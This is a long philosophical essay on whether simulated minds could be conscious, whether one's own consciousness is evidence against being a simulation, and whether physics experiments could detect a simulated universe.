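The best-known argument that silicon can be conscious is Chalmers's fading qualia argument, from *The Conscious Mind*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) It concerns what the actual laws of nature allow, so it is compatible with his view that zombies are possible under different laws. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets it out roughly as follows:

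1. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Suppose that Robot has silicon chips in place of Dave's neurons, connected so that they do exactly the same jobs, but experiences nothing.
2. We could turn Dave into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time. At some point on the way, his experience would have to disappear.
3. It might disappear all at once, when a particular neuron is replaced. But then the laws of nature would contain an abrupt and arbitrary break, unlike any we know of.
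4. Or it might fade. Then somebody halfway along, called Joe, would see a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears the crowd roar.
5. Joe's brain is organised just like Dave's, so he would say, and apparently believe, that the colours were bright and the crowd was deafening. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was feeling.
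6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

People do make mistakes about their own experience, as Dennett's card demonstration indicates, but Joe's mistake would be much larger. The philosopher Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, because his introspection is failing. Chalmers denies this because Joe's brain works as well as Dave's. Block reasonably replies that this assumes working well is only a matter of functional organisation, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

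Mogensen looks for a third outcome besides sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact of the matter about whether it is a bronze statue of Aristotle, but at no point is it a bronze statue of somebody else. Similarly, if Dave's experience is a pattern of activity across his whole brain, then halfway through the replacements it may be indeterminate whether Joe still has a brain, and so whether he has Dave's vivid experience. But at no point does Joe definitely have a dull experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

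Some philosophers think that vague words always have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, a single neuron must make the difference between having a brain and not having one, so Dave's vivid experience would vanish all at once. Mogensen does not find this absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in fainter and fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. The physical basis of an experience might fade in the same way while the colours in the experience stay bright to the end.

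The reply is ingenious, but it has to assume that no part of the brain produces experience except as part of a brain-wide pattern. Otherwise, if surgeons began with all the neurons that handle vision, we would expect Joe to keep hearing the crowd but lose his sight, and to go on insisting that he could see. That is just the sort of error that Chalmers finds incredible. In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of the reply. People with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it, so unnoticed blindness seems to occur in real life, which helps the reply a little.

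This shows that someone who thinks consciousness requires a brain can say what happens to Joe without absurdity, but it doesn't show that Robot is unconscious. The working paper concludes that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. The argument for silicon consciousness also covers only systems with the same organisation as a brain. Robot meets that condition because it has a chip in place of each neuron, wired in the same way, but a sim is a program running on a computer that may not be wired like a brain at all.

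### Whether a simulated brain works like a brain

Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, splits Bostrom's assumption in two:

- Matter with a suitable structure has human-like experiences.
- A computer that simulates a brain realistically has that structure.

Beisbart grants that a computer could be conscious but doubts that an ordinary computer would be conscious because it simulates a brain. Engineers could build special hardware with one small processor for each neuron, and its structure might be close enough to that of a brain. But an ordinary computer can simulate a brain one day and a galaxy the next on the same hardware. For its results to be useful, its successive states must correspond to those of the brain in the right order, but its parts do not act on one another the way neurons do. Beisbart thinks it would be unreasonable to conclude that a computer is conscious merely because it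 is simulating brains and not galaxies.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, reaches a similar conclusion from the details of how brains work. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he draws on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that two kinds of electrical activity matter for experience: the spikes that neurons fire, and slower, large-scale oscillations across the brain, which an EEG can detect. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the oscillations. Neurons that fire at slightly different times may contribute to the activity of different groups. Godfrey-Smith would bet that experience depends on physical details like these. A computer that stores and updates a number for the voltage at each point in the brain represents the oscillations but doesn't have them.

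Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a running simulation does more than represent a brain. Parts of the computer affect one another in real patterns of oscillation, so the computer reproduces the structure of the brain's activity at some level of abstraction. The disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness.

This seems to be the right diagnosis, but it leaves the problem unsolved. The stored value for one simulated neuron affects the stored value for another, but only through a processor that also handles everything else. The term "functionalism" doesn't settle whether such an indirect route counts as the right causal organisation, so a functionalist has to say. Experiments that rely on what subjects report won't settle it either, because a simulated Ruth would say the same things whichever level mattered.

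The two also disagree about neuron replacement. Godfrey-Smith argues that no chip would duplicate a neuron perfectly. Replacing one neuron might delay a movement of a patient's hand by a millisecond, and replacing many would change the patient's behaviour more, and perhaps their experience too. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so they cannot depend on exact timing, and any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did. He says a replacement brain only needs to be humanlike, and his argument works as long as patients don't report that their experience is fading. He thinks surgeons may perform such replacements in the coming decades, which would give us evidence.

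The point about noise is good, and the evidence would be worth having. If patients reported that the world was growing dim, that would be strong evidence against substrate independence. But if they reported no change, that would not fully establish substrate independence, because Mogensen's half-replaced Joe would also report no change.

Another argument for functionalism does not depend on surgery. A commenter on Mogensen's working paper points out that if consciousness had to be a kind of activity in neurons, we could know that aliens without neurons were unconscious without meeting them or learning how their behaviour depended on their internal workings. That does seem far too quick. But this objection only counts against requiring neurons specifically. It leaves open that consciousness requires some physical process that neurons and alien tissue might share and a stored list of voltages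 would lack.

### Analogue brains and digital chips

Another reason to doubt substrate independence comes from panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or some precursor of it, is a basic feature of matter like mass or charge. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (2021), Summers and Arvan combine this view with evidence that brains are analogue devices. For example, spikes of different sizes can have different effects, and neurons can influence one another through the electric fields around them.

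Summers and Arvan use a thermometer to explain the difference between analogue and digital. The mercury in an old-fashioned thermometer expands as the room gets warmer. A digital computer can simulate this by calculating numbers for the height of the mercury, but nothing in the computer expands. If experience consists of basic qualities of matter that vary continuously, a brain might combine them into a headache while a digital computer only calculated numbers for them. A sim would then have either no experience or an incoherent jumble of experience. *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* draws a similar conclusion about digital AI, which also depends on panpsychism being true.

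On this view, only biosims could live in a simulation, and Summers and Arvan doubt that posthumans would make many biosims with lives like ours. People usually enter virtual worlds to be wizards or rock stars, not to have ordinary experiences like meetings and headaches. Posthumans could try to build analogue computers instead, but a machine that copied every relevant physical quantity might be a brain.

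Summers and Arvan do not claim that panpsychism is true, and they allow that substrate independence might hold even if it is. Panpsychism alone gives no reason to favor brains over chips, because both consist of the same basic particles. Their argument depends on the further claim that experience needs continuously varying quantities. But the voltages in a chip also vary continuously, and they count as ones and zeros only because engineers design the circuits so that small differences don't affect the result.

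Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, base a theorem on how processors are designed and tested. They call consciousness dynamically relevant if, according to a theory of consciousness, it affects how a system's states change over time. Manufacturers design and test processors so that each state leads to the next exactly as the computation requires, and any deviation is prevented or suppressed. Consciousness therefore could not affect what a chip does next. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems that run on today's chips cannot be conscious.

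*The case for neurons* does not try to establish that consciousness is dynamically relevant, and epiphenomenalists would deny that it is. A functionalist could say that a conscious computation has many effects, but that the program's own steps produce them, so the chip does not have to deviate from its program. The theorem is therefore most troublesome for people who think that consciousness does something that computation alone would not do. It also concerns present-day chips. Posthumans could presumably build hardware that allowed the deviations, though they would have little reason to do so unless they were trying to make a computer conscious.

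### Ten percent of ten percent

Chalmers thinks that even a sceptic about all this should take the simulation hypothesis seriously. He asks Godfrey-Smith to put the probability that conscious humanlike sims are possible at just 10 percent, and the probability that unsimulated beings will create many of them at another 10 percent. If the two are independent:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That would make it 1 percent likely that most humanlike beings are sims. Chalmers himself puts the probability that we are living in a simulation much higher, at about 25 percent.

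Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10 percent, at least for roughly humanlike experience, but not the second. He thinks it extremely unlikely, "Not 10% or 1% unlikely", that somebody would create many billions of simulated people in enough detail to include all their hot showers, skateboard crashes and lungfuls of smoke. In reply to an earlier version of this doubt, Chalmers said that simulators would have the same motives as people who run simulations today. For example, if simulating whole universes took few resources, scientists would want to try out different laws of nature.

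The two probabilities also depend on each other. If only the broad outline of the brain's activity matters for consciousness, sims would need little computing power and a single enthusiast could make billions. If the fine electrical details matter, each sim would need far more, so fewer simulators would bother. N is therefore smallest in the most plausible scenarios where Godfrey-Smith is wrong about consciousness but right that detail is important.

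Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith disagree mostly about the resources simulations would take and why anyone would run them. They are closer on consciousness, since Chalmers calls biological views serious possibilities and Godfrey-Smith gives a one-in-ten chance that sims would be conscious. But if Ruth accepted Godfrey-Smith's estimate and used simple averaging, she could be at most 10 percent confident that she was a pure sim, even if she were sure that posthumans would run trillions of simulations.

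## Whether being conscious is evidence against being simulated

If no computer program can feel anything, Ruth seems to have a quick way to show that she is not a program herself:

1. I am conscious.
2. No pure sim is conscious.
3. So I am not a pure sim.

This argument has an advantage over most attempts to prove that we are not in a simulation. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines someone who offers as proof a forest, her beloved cat, her friends' loving behaviour and her own hunger. A good enough simulation could send her brain the same signals, so none of these proves that she is outside one. But Chalmers calls consciousness a harder case. A simulated forest only has to look like a forest, but a person would notice if her simulated headache did not hurt.

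Chalmers accepts that, if no simulation could have experiences, the fact that we have them "rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from the start" (quoted in Barta 2024, *Zombies in the Basement?*). Consciousness would then be a nonsim sign, his term for evidence that one is not in a simulation. But he rejects the premise that pure sims cannot be conscious, because he thinks consciousness depends on structure and a computer could have the right structure.

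Even if the argument succeeds, Ruth could still be a biosim, with a living brain wired into a simulation. Chalmers uses biosims in the excerpt to set the problem of consciousness aside, and concludes that we can never prove we are not in a simulation. But there are probably few biosims. Godfrey-Smith (2023) assumes that any simulation using living bodies would take a lot of resources, partly because it is hard to turn electricity into a good fuel. Summers and Arvan add that a civilisation advanced enough to build one would probably be too morally advanced to enslave people in it. Volunteers would presumably want a way to quit, and dying is the only evident way to quit our world. So if Ruth could rule out being a pure sim, she would have little reason left to suspect that she was simulated.

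### How much the evidence is worth

Let S be the hypothesis that Ruth is a pure sim, U the hypothesis that she is unsimulated, and C the fact that she is conscious. Assume that all unsimulated people are conscious, and let c be the share of pure sims that are. Then:

Prob(S given C) / Prob(U given C) = c × Prob(S) / Prob(U)

Suppose there are 100 pure sims for every unsimulated person. Before Ruth considers her consciousness, the odds that she is a sim are 100 to 1. If no sims are conscious, her headache proves she is not a sim, and the odds fall to zero. If half of them are conscious, the odds fall only to 50 to 1, so the headache is weak evidence. If all of them are conscious, the odds stay at 100 to 1 and the headache is not evidence either way.

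The share could be low even if computers can be conscious, because programmers might fill a simulation with unconscious extras. But in an email exchange that Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog, Bostrom suggested that it may be impossible to make realistic replicas of people without simulating them in enough detail to make them conscious. Schwitzgebel replied that he had been alone in his office for half an hour, and that if his simulation had lasted only that long, unconscious programs could probably have faked the people he had dealt with online.

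Ruth doesn't know what c is, so she again has to choose between averaging over the possibilities and weighting them by how many observers they contain. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all pure sims are conscious and that none are. If she puts c = 0.5 into the formula, which amounts to weighting, her headache barely changes her confidence that she is a sim. If she averages instead, the headache halves that confidence.

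To use the formula this way, Ruth has to start as though she might be any of the 101 beings, including the unconscious ones, and then discover that she is conscious. But she was never in that position, because a being with no experiences doesn't discover whether it has any. Averaging therefore seems better here too, and how strongly her headache is evidence about whether she is simulated depends on how confident she is that pure sims feel nothing.

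Ruth needs good reason to believe that pure sims feel nothing, even if it is true. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) points out that "likely" here means likely on one's evidence, so it could be likely that I am a sim even if, unknown to me, conscious simulations are impossible. If Ruth merely guessed that they were impossible, her argument might be sound, but it would not justify her in believing its conclusion.

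### A hundred and one notes

Suppose we do know that sims feel nothing. One human and 100 unconscious sims, all of whom behave like ordinary people, each type the same note: "I am conscious, so I am not a sim." A reader gets one of the notes at random. She knows how many writers of each kind there are, so she should think there is a 1 in 101 chance that the note is true. Yet the human was right, and seems to have had an excellent reason for what they wrote.

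The reader's and the human's positions don't conflict, because the reader has only public evidence, while the human can also feel her own headache. She could even hold both positions at once. If she drew her own note from the pile without recognising it, she should think it about 1 percent likely to be true, while being certain that she was conscious. If she then recognised the note by her own typing mistake, she could be certain that it was true as well.

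Whether the human used a reliable method depends on how we describe it. If the method is "type whatever your brain or program leads you to type", it goes wrong 100 times out of 101, and someone might object that nobody can know anything that way. If it is "judge that you are in pain because you feel pain", it never goes wrong here, and only the human can use it. The second description is fair if her pain helps to cause her judgement. If pain has no effects, she looks more like a juror who convicts a guilty man because of his haircut, and it is harder to see why she deserves more credit than the sims.

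In the emails, Schwitzgebel gave a similar example. Suppose 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon. It would be very controversial to say that the real Napoleon, on learning this, should become only 1/10,000 confident that he is Napoleon, because his grounds differ from theirs. Schwitzgebel admitted that Napoleon differs in important ways from a person who wonders whether she is a sim. One difference favours the human in the example. A deluded man might have vivid apparent memories of Austerlitz, so Napoleon's memories might not feel special, but an unconscious sim has no headache at all.

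Bostrom answered that people who insisted on betting that they were the exception would "soon deplete their kids' college funds". If all 101 writers bet at even odds that they are not sims, 100 of them lose. Jeremy, a commenter on the blog, replied that we can give different people different advice. Napoleon should bet that he is Napoleon and the others should not, and if they all took this advice, most of them would keep their money. Schwitzgebel agreed. The advice "bet only if you are conscious" would not help the sims, though, who would say they were conscious and place the bet. So it would be foolish to finance all 101 bets, but that is because the financier can't tell the writers apart, and it doesn't mean the human made a bad bet.

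The unconscious sims may not be reasoning at all. They reason in a minimal sense, because their programs take them from one sentence to another by logically valid steps. In that sense, their argument is valid but has a false premise. Some philosophers would say that real thought requires consciousness, so 100 of the notes express no thoughts, like lines on a beach that happen to look like writing. On that view, nobody has ever used the argument and been wrong. This helps the argument less than it seems to, because a person who wondered whether she was conscious would also have to wonder whether she was thinking. The human's best reply to the sims is still to point to the headache she feels.

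### Whether humans and sims have the same evidence

Bostrom's own argument concerns sims who do have experiences. Brian Weatherson argued that even they might lack a human's evidence. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, looked for a general rule behind Bostrom's indifference principle and suggested this one, where Φ is any property and f_Φ is the fraction of humanlike beings who have it:

Cr(I am Φ, given f_Φ = x) = x

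The rule needs restrictions, since someone may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does. Weatherson argued that the rule is hard to restrict correctly. Suppose that 90 percent of humanlike beings are sims, and that last night Ruth stubbed her toe in such peculiar circumstances that almost nobody else has had a similar experience. Call someone a "suman" if she is either a human who has had such an experience or a sim who hasn't. Since hardly anyone has had one, about 90 percent of humanlike beings are sumans. If Ruth were 90 percent confident that she was a sim and 90 percent confident that she was a suman, she would have to be at least 80 percent confident that she was both. But Ruth knows that she isn't both, because she has had the experience and a sim who is a suman has not.

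Weatherson answered the objection that "suman" is a silly, made-up property by arguing that this makes things worse for Bostrom, because evidence normally has more bearing on natural hypotheses than on artificial ones. It would be odd if everything Ruth knew bore on whether she was a suman and nothing bore on whether she was human. He also warned that having no reason to think an experience is more common among humans is different from having a reason to think that it isn't. The warning is fair, but we do have some reason to think that it isn't, because ancestor-simulations are meant to reproduce human lives, including experiences such as stubbing a toe.

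Weatherson's other objection is more relevant to consciousness. Bostrom's argument assumes that people with the same experiences have the same evidence, which some philosophers deny. Timothy Williamson holds that seeing a dagger provides different evidence from hallucinating one, even if the person can't tell which she is doing. W. V. Quine held that our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs, and a sim has no sense organs. On either view, a human could have evidence that she is human, although a sim with matching experiences would also think she had it. Weatherson concluded only that it is permissible to be very confident that one is human, not that it is rationally required.

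Chalmers's example of the holographic zebras was a reply to this objection, and he gives another example in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. A reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just been given a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Chalmers concludes that even if you weren't drugged and the cat is real, you should be only 50 percent confident that it is there. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a view on which you might still *know* that the cat is there, but even she would call it unreasonable to keep believing it. Chalmers's conclusion seems right, and it makes external evidence much less useful against the simulation argument.

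Bostrom says in his FAQ, which refers to his 2005 reply to Weatherson, that the simulation argument differs from traditional sceptical arguments about demons and brains in vats. The traditional sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to remove it, whereas Bostrom starts by granting that the world is as we believe it to be, then offers empirical reasons, mostly about future technology, for changing our minds. This weakens the appeal to desks and daggers. Even if Ruth started with excellent evidence that her desk was real, she isn't entitled to ignore what she later learns about how many desks are simulated.

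These replies do not work against the argument from consciousness. Seeing a hologram of a zebra can be just like seeing a zebra, so learning about holograms undermines the evidence of someone who is looking at a real zebra. But if pure sims feel nothing, none of them has an experience just like Ruth's headache. Someone who disagrees with Weatherson and thinks that evidence consists entirely of experience can still accept that the headache is evidence against being a pure sim.

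People widely accept this sort of reasoning, as *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Mike Schneider and Ken Olum, 2013) unintentionally illustrates. The paper argues that an observer, Ruth, should count simulations of herself among the observers she might be, because a simulated brain's states match those of the real one and she can't tell which she is. Schneider and Olum assumed that a faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious. They then imagined a second computer that only copies each state from the one running the simulation, and a magnetic tape that only stores the states. They found no clear reason to exclude these from the observers Ruth might be, and called the result deeply troubling.

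Most of us would say that Ruth can't be a tape, because she has a headache and tapes don't feel anything. The argument from consciousness has the same form, with "pure sim" in place of "tape". It sounds much less convincing only because we are much less sure that pure sims feel nothing.

### Why the number of sims might not matter

Bostrom also replied to Schwitzgebel that if everybody with our observations were a sim, we could deduce that we were sims. So as the fraction of such people who are sims rises from 90 percent to 99 percent to 99.9 percent, our confidence that we are sims should approach certainty gradually, rather than jump there only when the fraction reaches 100 percent.

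Adlam considers the same argument in reverse. If no observer with my experiences is a sim, I can be certain that I am not one. So if just one in a thousand is a sim, surely I should be nearly certain. She replies that the certainty in the case with no sims could come from either of two claims:

- I am one of the observers with these experiences who is not a sim.
- Nobody could have these experiences and be a sim.

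Suppose there are no sims, and I am certain I'm not one because nobody could have my experiences and be a sim. Adding one sim with the same experiences makes that claim false, rather than 99.9 percent likely. Adlam argues that if my certainty came from that claim, it implies nothing about how confident I should be when there is one sim.

Consciousness could support the claim that nobody with Ruth's experiences is a pure sim. A scientist who didn't know who Ruth was could still consider whether a program could have a headache. If no program could, it doesn't matter how many simulations posthumans run, because none of the sims would have her headache. But a single conscious sim with exactly her experiences would refute the claim, and Ruth would then need some other way to decide how likely she was to be that sim.

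Adlam thinks reason doesn't require any particular answer in such a case. Her reply to the continuity argument only removes one reason for thinking otherwise, so it doesn't establish this. If a billion people had Ruth's experiences and just one was a sim, it would still seem strange for Ruth to be confident that she was the sim. Bostrom also imagined someone who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If she woke each morning certain she was outside it, she would be wrong half the time. Adlam could accept this example, because a physical process determines where the person is each day, so it is not a case of pure self-location.

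### A theorist with a simulated brain

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan (2015), a professor of cognitive robotics, imagined what would happen if Giulio Tononi used the argument from consciousness and turned out to have a digital brain. Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, and Christof Koch hold that even a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a human brain would feel nothing, because an ordinary digital computer has too little integrated information, or φ.

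In the story, tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge. They switch off his neurons one by one and pass the neurons' signals to an outside computer, which simulates what the neurons were doing. Eventually all his biological neurons are inactive and a program controls his body. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. He still lives in the ordinary world, so he isn't a sim, but his brain is a simulation. He behaves exactly as before, so he still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. If somebody asks how he knows he isn't a digital simulation, he says that he is conscious and that digital simulations can't be.

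Then his doctors show him a scan of his head. He has three options:

- Refuse to believe the scan.
- Admit that he is not conscious.
- Give up the view that a digital simulation can't be conscious.

The twin would be unreasonable to reject the scan if the evidence was good enough. Shanahan thinks the twin is also very unlikely to deny being conscious, because Tononi and Koch call consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and whatever makes the original Tononi say so has a counterpart in the twin. The twin's remaining option is to give up the theory. The original Tononi would have to say that his twin was mistaken and was a zombie, something that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

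The story reverses the argument from consciousness. "I am conscious, and digital brains can't be, so my brain isn't digital" becomes "I am conscious, and my brain is digital, so digital brains can be conscious." Both arguments are valid, but if Ruth saw the scan and her head hurt, she should accept the second, because she is surer of her headache than of any theory about computers. Evidence that she was a pure sim would then also be evidence that pure sims can be conscious.

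However, this does not show that the theory is false. A person can reasonably believe that her pond has no fish while admitting that she would change her mind if she saw one. If Tononi is right, the twin has no experience that contradicts the theory, and his change of mind is a mistake, though it sounds sensible. We can't settle this by asking him, since he would say the same thing whether or not Tononi is right.

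To press the point, Shanahan imagines that the doctors switch Tononi to his digital brain, torture him, and switch him back. According to the theory nobody suffered, though he now has horrible memories. They then offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memories before they wake his neurons. If he really believed his theory, he should accept, but Shanahan doubts that anybody would. That seems right, though refusing is compatible with high confidence in the theory. Someone who was 95 percent sure that she would feel nothing could sensibly decline a 5 percent chance of torture. But her refusal does show that she isn't certain that digital brains feel nothing, so the argument from consciousness can't make her certain that she isn't a pure sim.

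Shanahan also thinks that Tononi is no more justified than his twin in claiming to be conscious. A machine could calculate its own φ and report the result, and a digital copy of that machine would correctly report that it was unconscious. But people don't decide that they are conscious by measuring φ, so Shanahan concludes that φ plays no causal role in what they say about being conscious. This goes too far, because the feedback loops that give Tononi's brain its high φ presumably help to produce his words, whether or not he measures anything. The twin shows that the same words could come from something without those loops. Tononi's words are therefore poor evidence to other people that he is conscious, as words about consciousness generally are, but he may have evidence besides his words.

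### Whether only sims could be conscious

People who use the argument from consciousness usually assume that unsimulated brains are conscious and ask whether sims are too. Barta points out that it could be the other way round. Perhaps experience can occur only in a simulation, so that the people who built ours are zombies. He distinguishes four views:

| What can be conscious | Unsimulated brains | Pure sims | What Ruth's headache would indicate |
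|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated brains only | Yes | No | She is not a pure sim |
| Sims only | No | Yes | She is a sim |
| Anything with the right structure | Yes | Yes | Nothing either way |
| Only the relation between a simulation and whatever runs it | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | It depends on which levels of simulation produce consciousness |

The view in the last row is the strangest. Barta compares consciousness on this view to a spark, which needs both flint and steel. It might arise from every simulation, only from the first simulation above the unsimulated world, or only from simulations inside other simulations. What Ruth could infer from her headache about where she was would be different in each case.

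Barta argues that we should take the view that only sims are conscious as seriously as its opposite. Ruth can't object that she is conscious and has a biological brain, because whether her brain is biological is part of the dispute. She has only her experience to go on, and she can't tell from it what it is made of. Barta doesn't think either view deserves much confidence, but he thinks they cancel out, and he expects any further views to cancel out too. So he agrees with Chalmers that consciousness is not a sign either way, without assuming that computers can be conscious.

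Whether the two views cancel depends on how Ruth does the calculation. Suppose she gives each of them 10 percent and gives the remaining 80 percent to the view that the right structure is enough. A sim then has a 90 percent chance of being conscious, and so does an unsimulated person, so the odds formula leaves her where she started. If she averages instead, with 100 sims for each unsimulated person, she gets:

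0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 100/101 = 0.89

Without the two views, she would be 99 percent confident that she was a sim. The view that only sims are conscious can raise that figure by just one percentage point, while the opposite view can lower it to zero. So by this method her headache still counts somewhat against being a sim, even if she finds the two views equally plausible.

The two views also don't seem equally plausible. If only unsimulated people are conscious, unconscious sims talk about pain because programmers copied the behaviour of people who felt it. If only sims are conscious, the first people to talk about pain had never felt any. They then simulated their ancestors, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the sims, who were programmed to say the same things, had feelings that matched the words. Barta is right that the second view is coherent, and Ruth's experience doesn't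 rule it out, but she should give it much less weight than the first.

### What illusionists should conclude

Barta reads people like Dennett as denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. He sets them aside because they would say that neither sims nor unsimulated people have it. Illusionists therefore have to reject the first step of the argument from consciousness. If "conscious" means having phenomenal feels, then on their view Ruth is wrong when she says "I am conscious", so her claim can't be evidence about whether she is simulated.

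Illusionists could restate the argument in terms of something they do believe in. Frankish thinks that Ruth has an inner life because her brain represents its own states to itself in a certain way. Ruth could argue that she is not a pure sim because she has this kind of inner life and no pure sim does. But it is much harder to defend the claim that pure sims lack this kind of inner life, because a detailed simulation of her brain would apparently have states that played the same roles. A commenter on Mogensen's working paper who favours illusionism notes that the view is generally functionalist, and does not see how it could deny that digital simulations of brains are conscious in whatever sense we are.

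An illusionist could still agree with Beisbart that an ordinary computer doesn't have the causal organisation of the brain it simulates. In that case sims might lack even the illusion of consciousness. But illusionists can't say, as Godfrey-Smith can, that sims might have all the right representations and lack only the feeling.

Illusionists should also describe the 101 notes differently. If the sims represent their own states just as the human does, the human has no further feeling that they lack. All 101 writers are then conscious in the illusionist's sense, and none is conscious in the phenomenal sense. The human has no private evidence that sets her apart, so without other evidence she should think it 100/101 likely that she is a sim. Illusionism therefore removes one of the main reasons for resisting Bostrom's conclusion. An illusionist who wants to resist it has to argue that such detailed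 simulations are too difficult to make, or that hardly anybody will make them.

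## Whether anyone could detect a simulation from inside

Ruth can't tell from her headache what her brain is made of, so she might look for signs of a simulation in the world around her. Physicists have proposed several ways to look, and a few have argued that our universe cannot be a simulation. All of these results depend on assumptions about the simulators' computer or the universe it runs in.

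### Perfect and imperfect simulations

Although a simulation could reproduce any evidence that we are outside one, Chalmers thinks we could get very strong evidence that we are inside one. In the Nautilus excerpt, he imagines simulators lifting the Sydney Harbour Bridge and turning it upside down, showing him the simulation's source code, or giving him buttons that move mountains. That would probably convince him, but it wouldn't be proof, because he might be hallucinating or wizards in an unsimulated world might be tricking him. When Neo takes the red pill in *The Matrix* and wakes up in a different reality, he shouldn't be sure that he has left a simulation either, since the pill might have put him into one.

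Chalmers distinguishes perfect simulations, which follow all the laws of physics faithfully, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. Only an imperfect simulation can leave traces. Let P be the hypothesis that Ruth is in a perfect simulation, U the hypothesis that she is unsimulated, and O anything she might observe around her. Then:

Prob(O given P) = Prob(O given U)

No observation of this kind can change the odds between a perfect simulation and an unsimulated world, so any confidence someone has that they are in a perfect simulation must come from something else, such as Bostrom's argument. An upside-down bridge in the sky would be evidence of an imperfect simulation, because it is much more likely there than in an unsimulated world.

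The absence of glitches is also evidence against being in an imperfect simulation, though it is hard to say how much. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking she is equally likely to be unsimulated or in an imperfect simulation. If half of all imperfect simulations would have produced an obvious glitch by now, and she has seen none, the odds become two to one that she is unsimulated. But one half is a guess, and she has no way to check it.

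Simulators might accept imperfections to save computing power. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, whereas simulating a single human mind might take 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰. Simulations that need less computing power should therefore be more common, and they may have more bugs. But nobody inside a simulation knows whether 10⁸⁰ operations per second is a lot for the people running it.

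Simulators could also repair the damage by rewinding the simulation, as Bostrom suggested. Ted, a commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, argues that any civilisation able to simulate our corner of the universe could easily write a program that detects when people have found a glitch. He allows that the simulators may instead want to see how we react.

### A grid in space

Physicists already simulate tiny pieces of the universe. To calculate how the strong nuclear force holds protons together, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, a technique called lattice QCD. The simulated regions are a few femtometres wide, and a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) is roughly the size of a proton. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would observe if our universe were a much larger calculation of the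 same kind.

If L is the width of the simulated region and b is the distance between neighbouring grid points, the cost of these calculations grows roughly as:

L⁵ / b⁶

A grid twice as wide requires 32 times as much computation, and one with half the spacing requires 64 times as much. Simulators with limited computing power would therefore have a good reason to keep the grid coarse.

A cubic grid has preferred directions, so the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum depends slightly on the direction it travels, for example along a row of points or diagonally. The effect is negligible at low energies but grows as the particle's energy approaches the maximum the grid allows, about 1/b in the units physicists use. The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles that reach the Earth from space.

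Cosmic rays have an energy limit for another reason. Protons above a certain energy collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space and lose energy until they fall below the limit. Beane and colleagues put this limit at about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures*, a 2026 review by Vidal, Fields and colleagues, gives 5 × 10¹⁹. Astronomers see a decline in cosmic rays at very high energies.

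If the grid were coarse enough to cause this decline itself, the most energetic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If it were much finer, collisions with the radiation would stop the rays first and hide the grid. Since cosmic rays do reach these energies, the grid cannot be any coarser than:

b ≈ 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 1/b ≈ 10¹¹ GeV

That is about a trillionth the size of a proton. Precise measurements of magnetism and of the strength of electromagnetism gave much weaker limits on 1/b, around 4 × 10⁷ and 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

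These limits apply only if the simulators use a cubic grid. The two weaker ones also require the simulators to put particles on it with the standard method that needs the least computing power. Beane and colleagues admit that probably only the earliest universe simulations would use such a crude method, since physicists already have better ones that hide most of the effects. They still conclude that we could in principle discover simulators with finite resources. This seems too optimistic, because a finite computer could use a grid too fine for us ever to measure, or might not represent space as a grid at all.

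Even finding the cubic pattern would not show that we live in a simulation. Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction could also make space look different in different directions. Space might also be a grid that nobody computed. We have no original universe to compare ours with, so if the simulators' approximation were completely regular, we would probably call it a law of physics.

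### Drawing only what the players see

Video games save computing power by drawing only what a player is looking at. *On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) proposes variations on the double-slit experiment to test whether our universe works the same way.

In the double-slit experiment, physicists send particles one at a time through a barrier with two slits and record where each one hits a screen. If nothing registers which slit each particle goes through, the hits build up into light and dark bands, as waves would produce. If a detector registers the slit, the bands disappear. Campbell and colleagues predict that the bands disappear only if information about the slit is available to an experimenter when she looks at the pattern, because only then does the simulation have to supply it. On their account, the bands would remain if a detector registered the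 slit but the information was unavailable to her.

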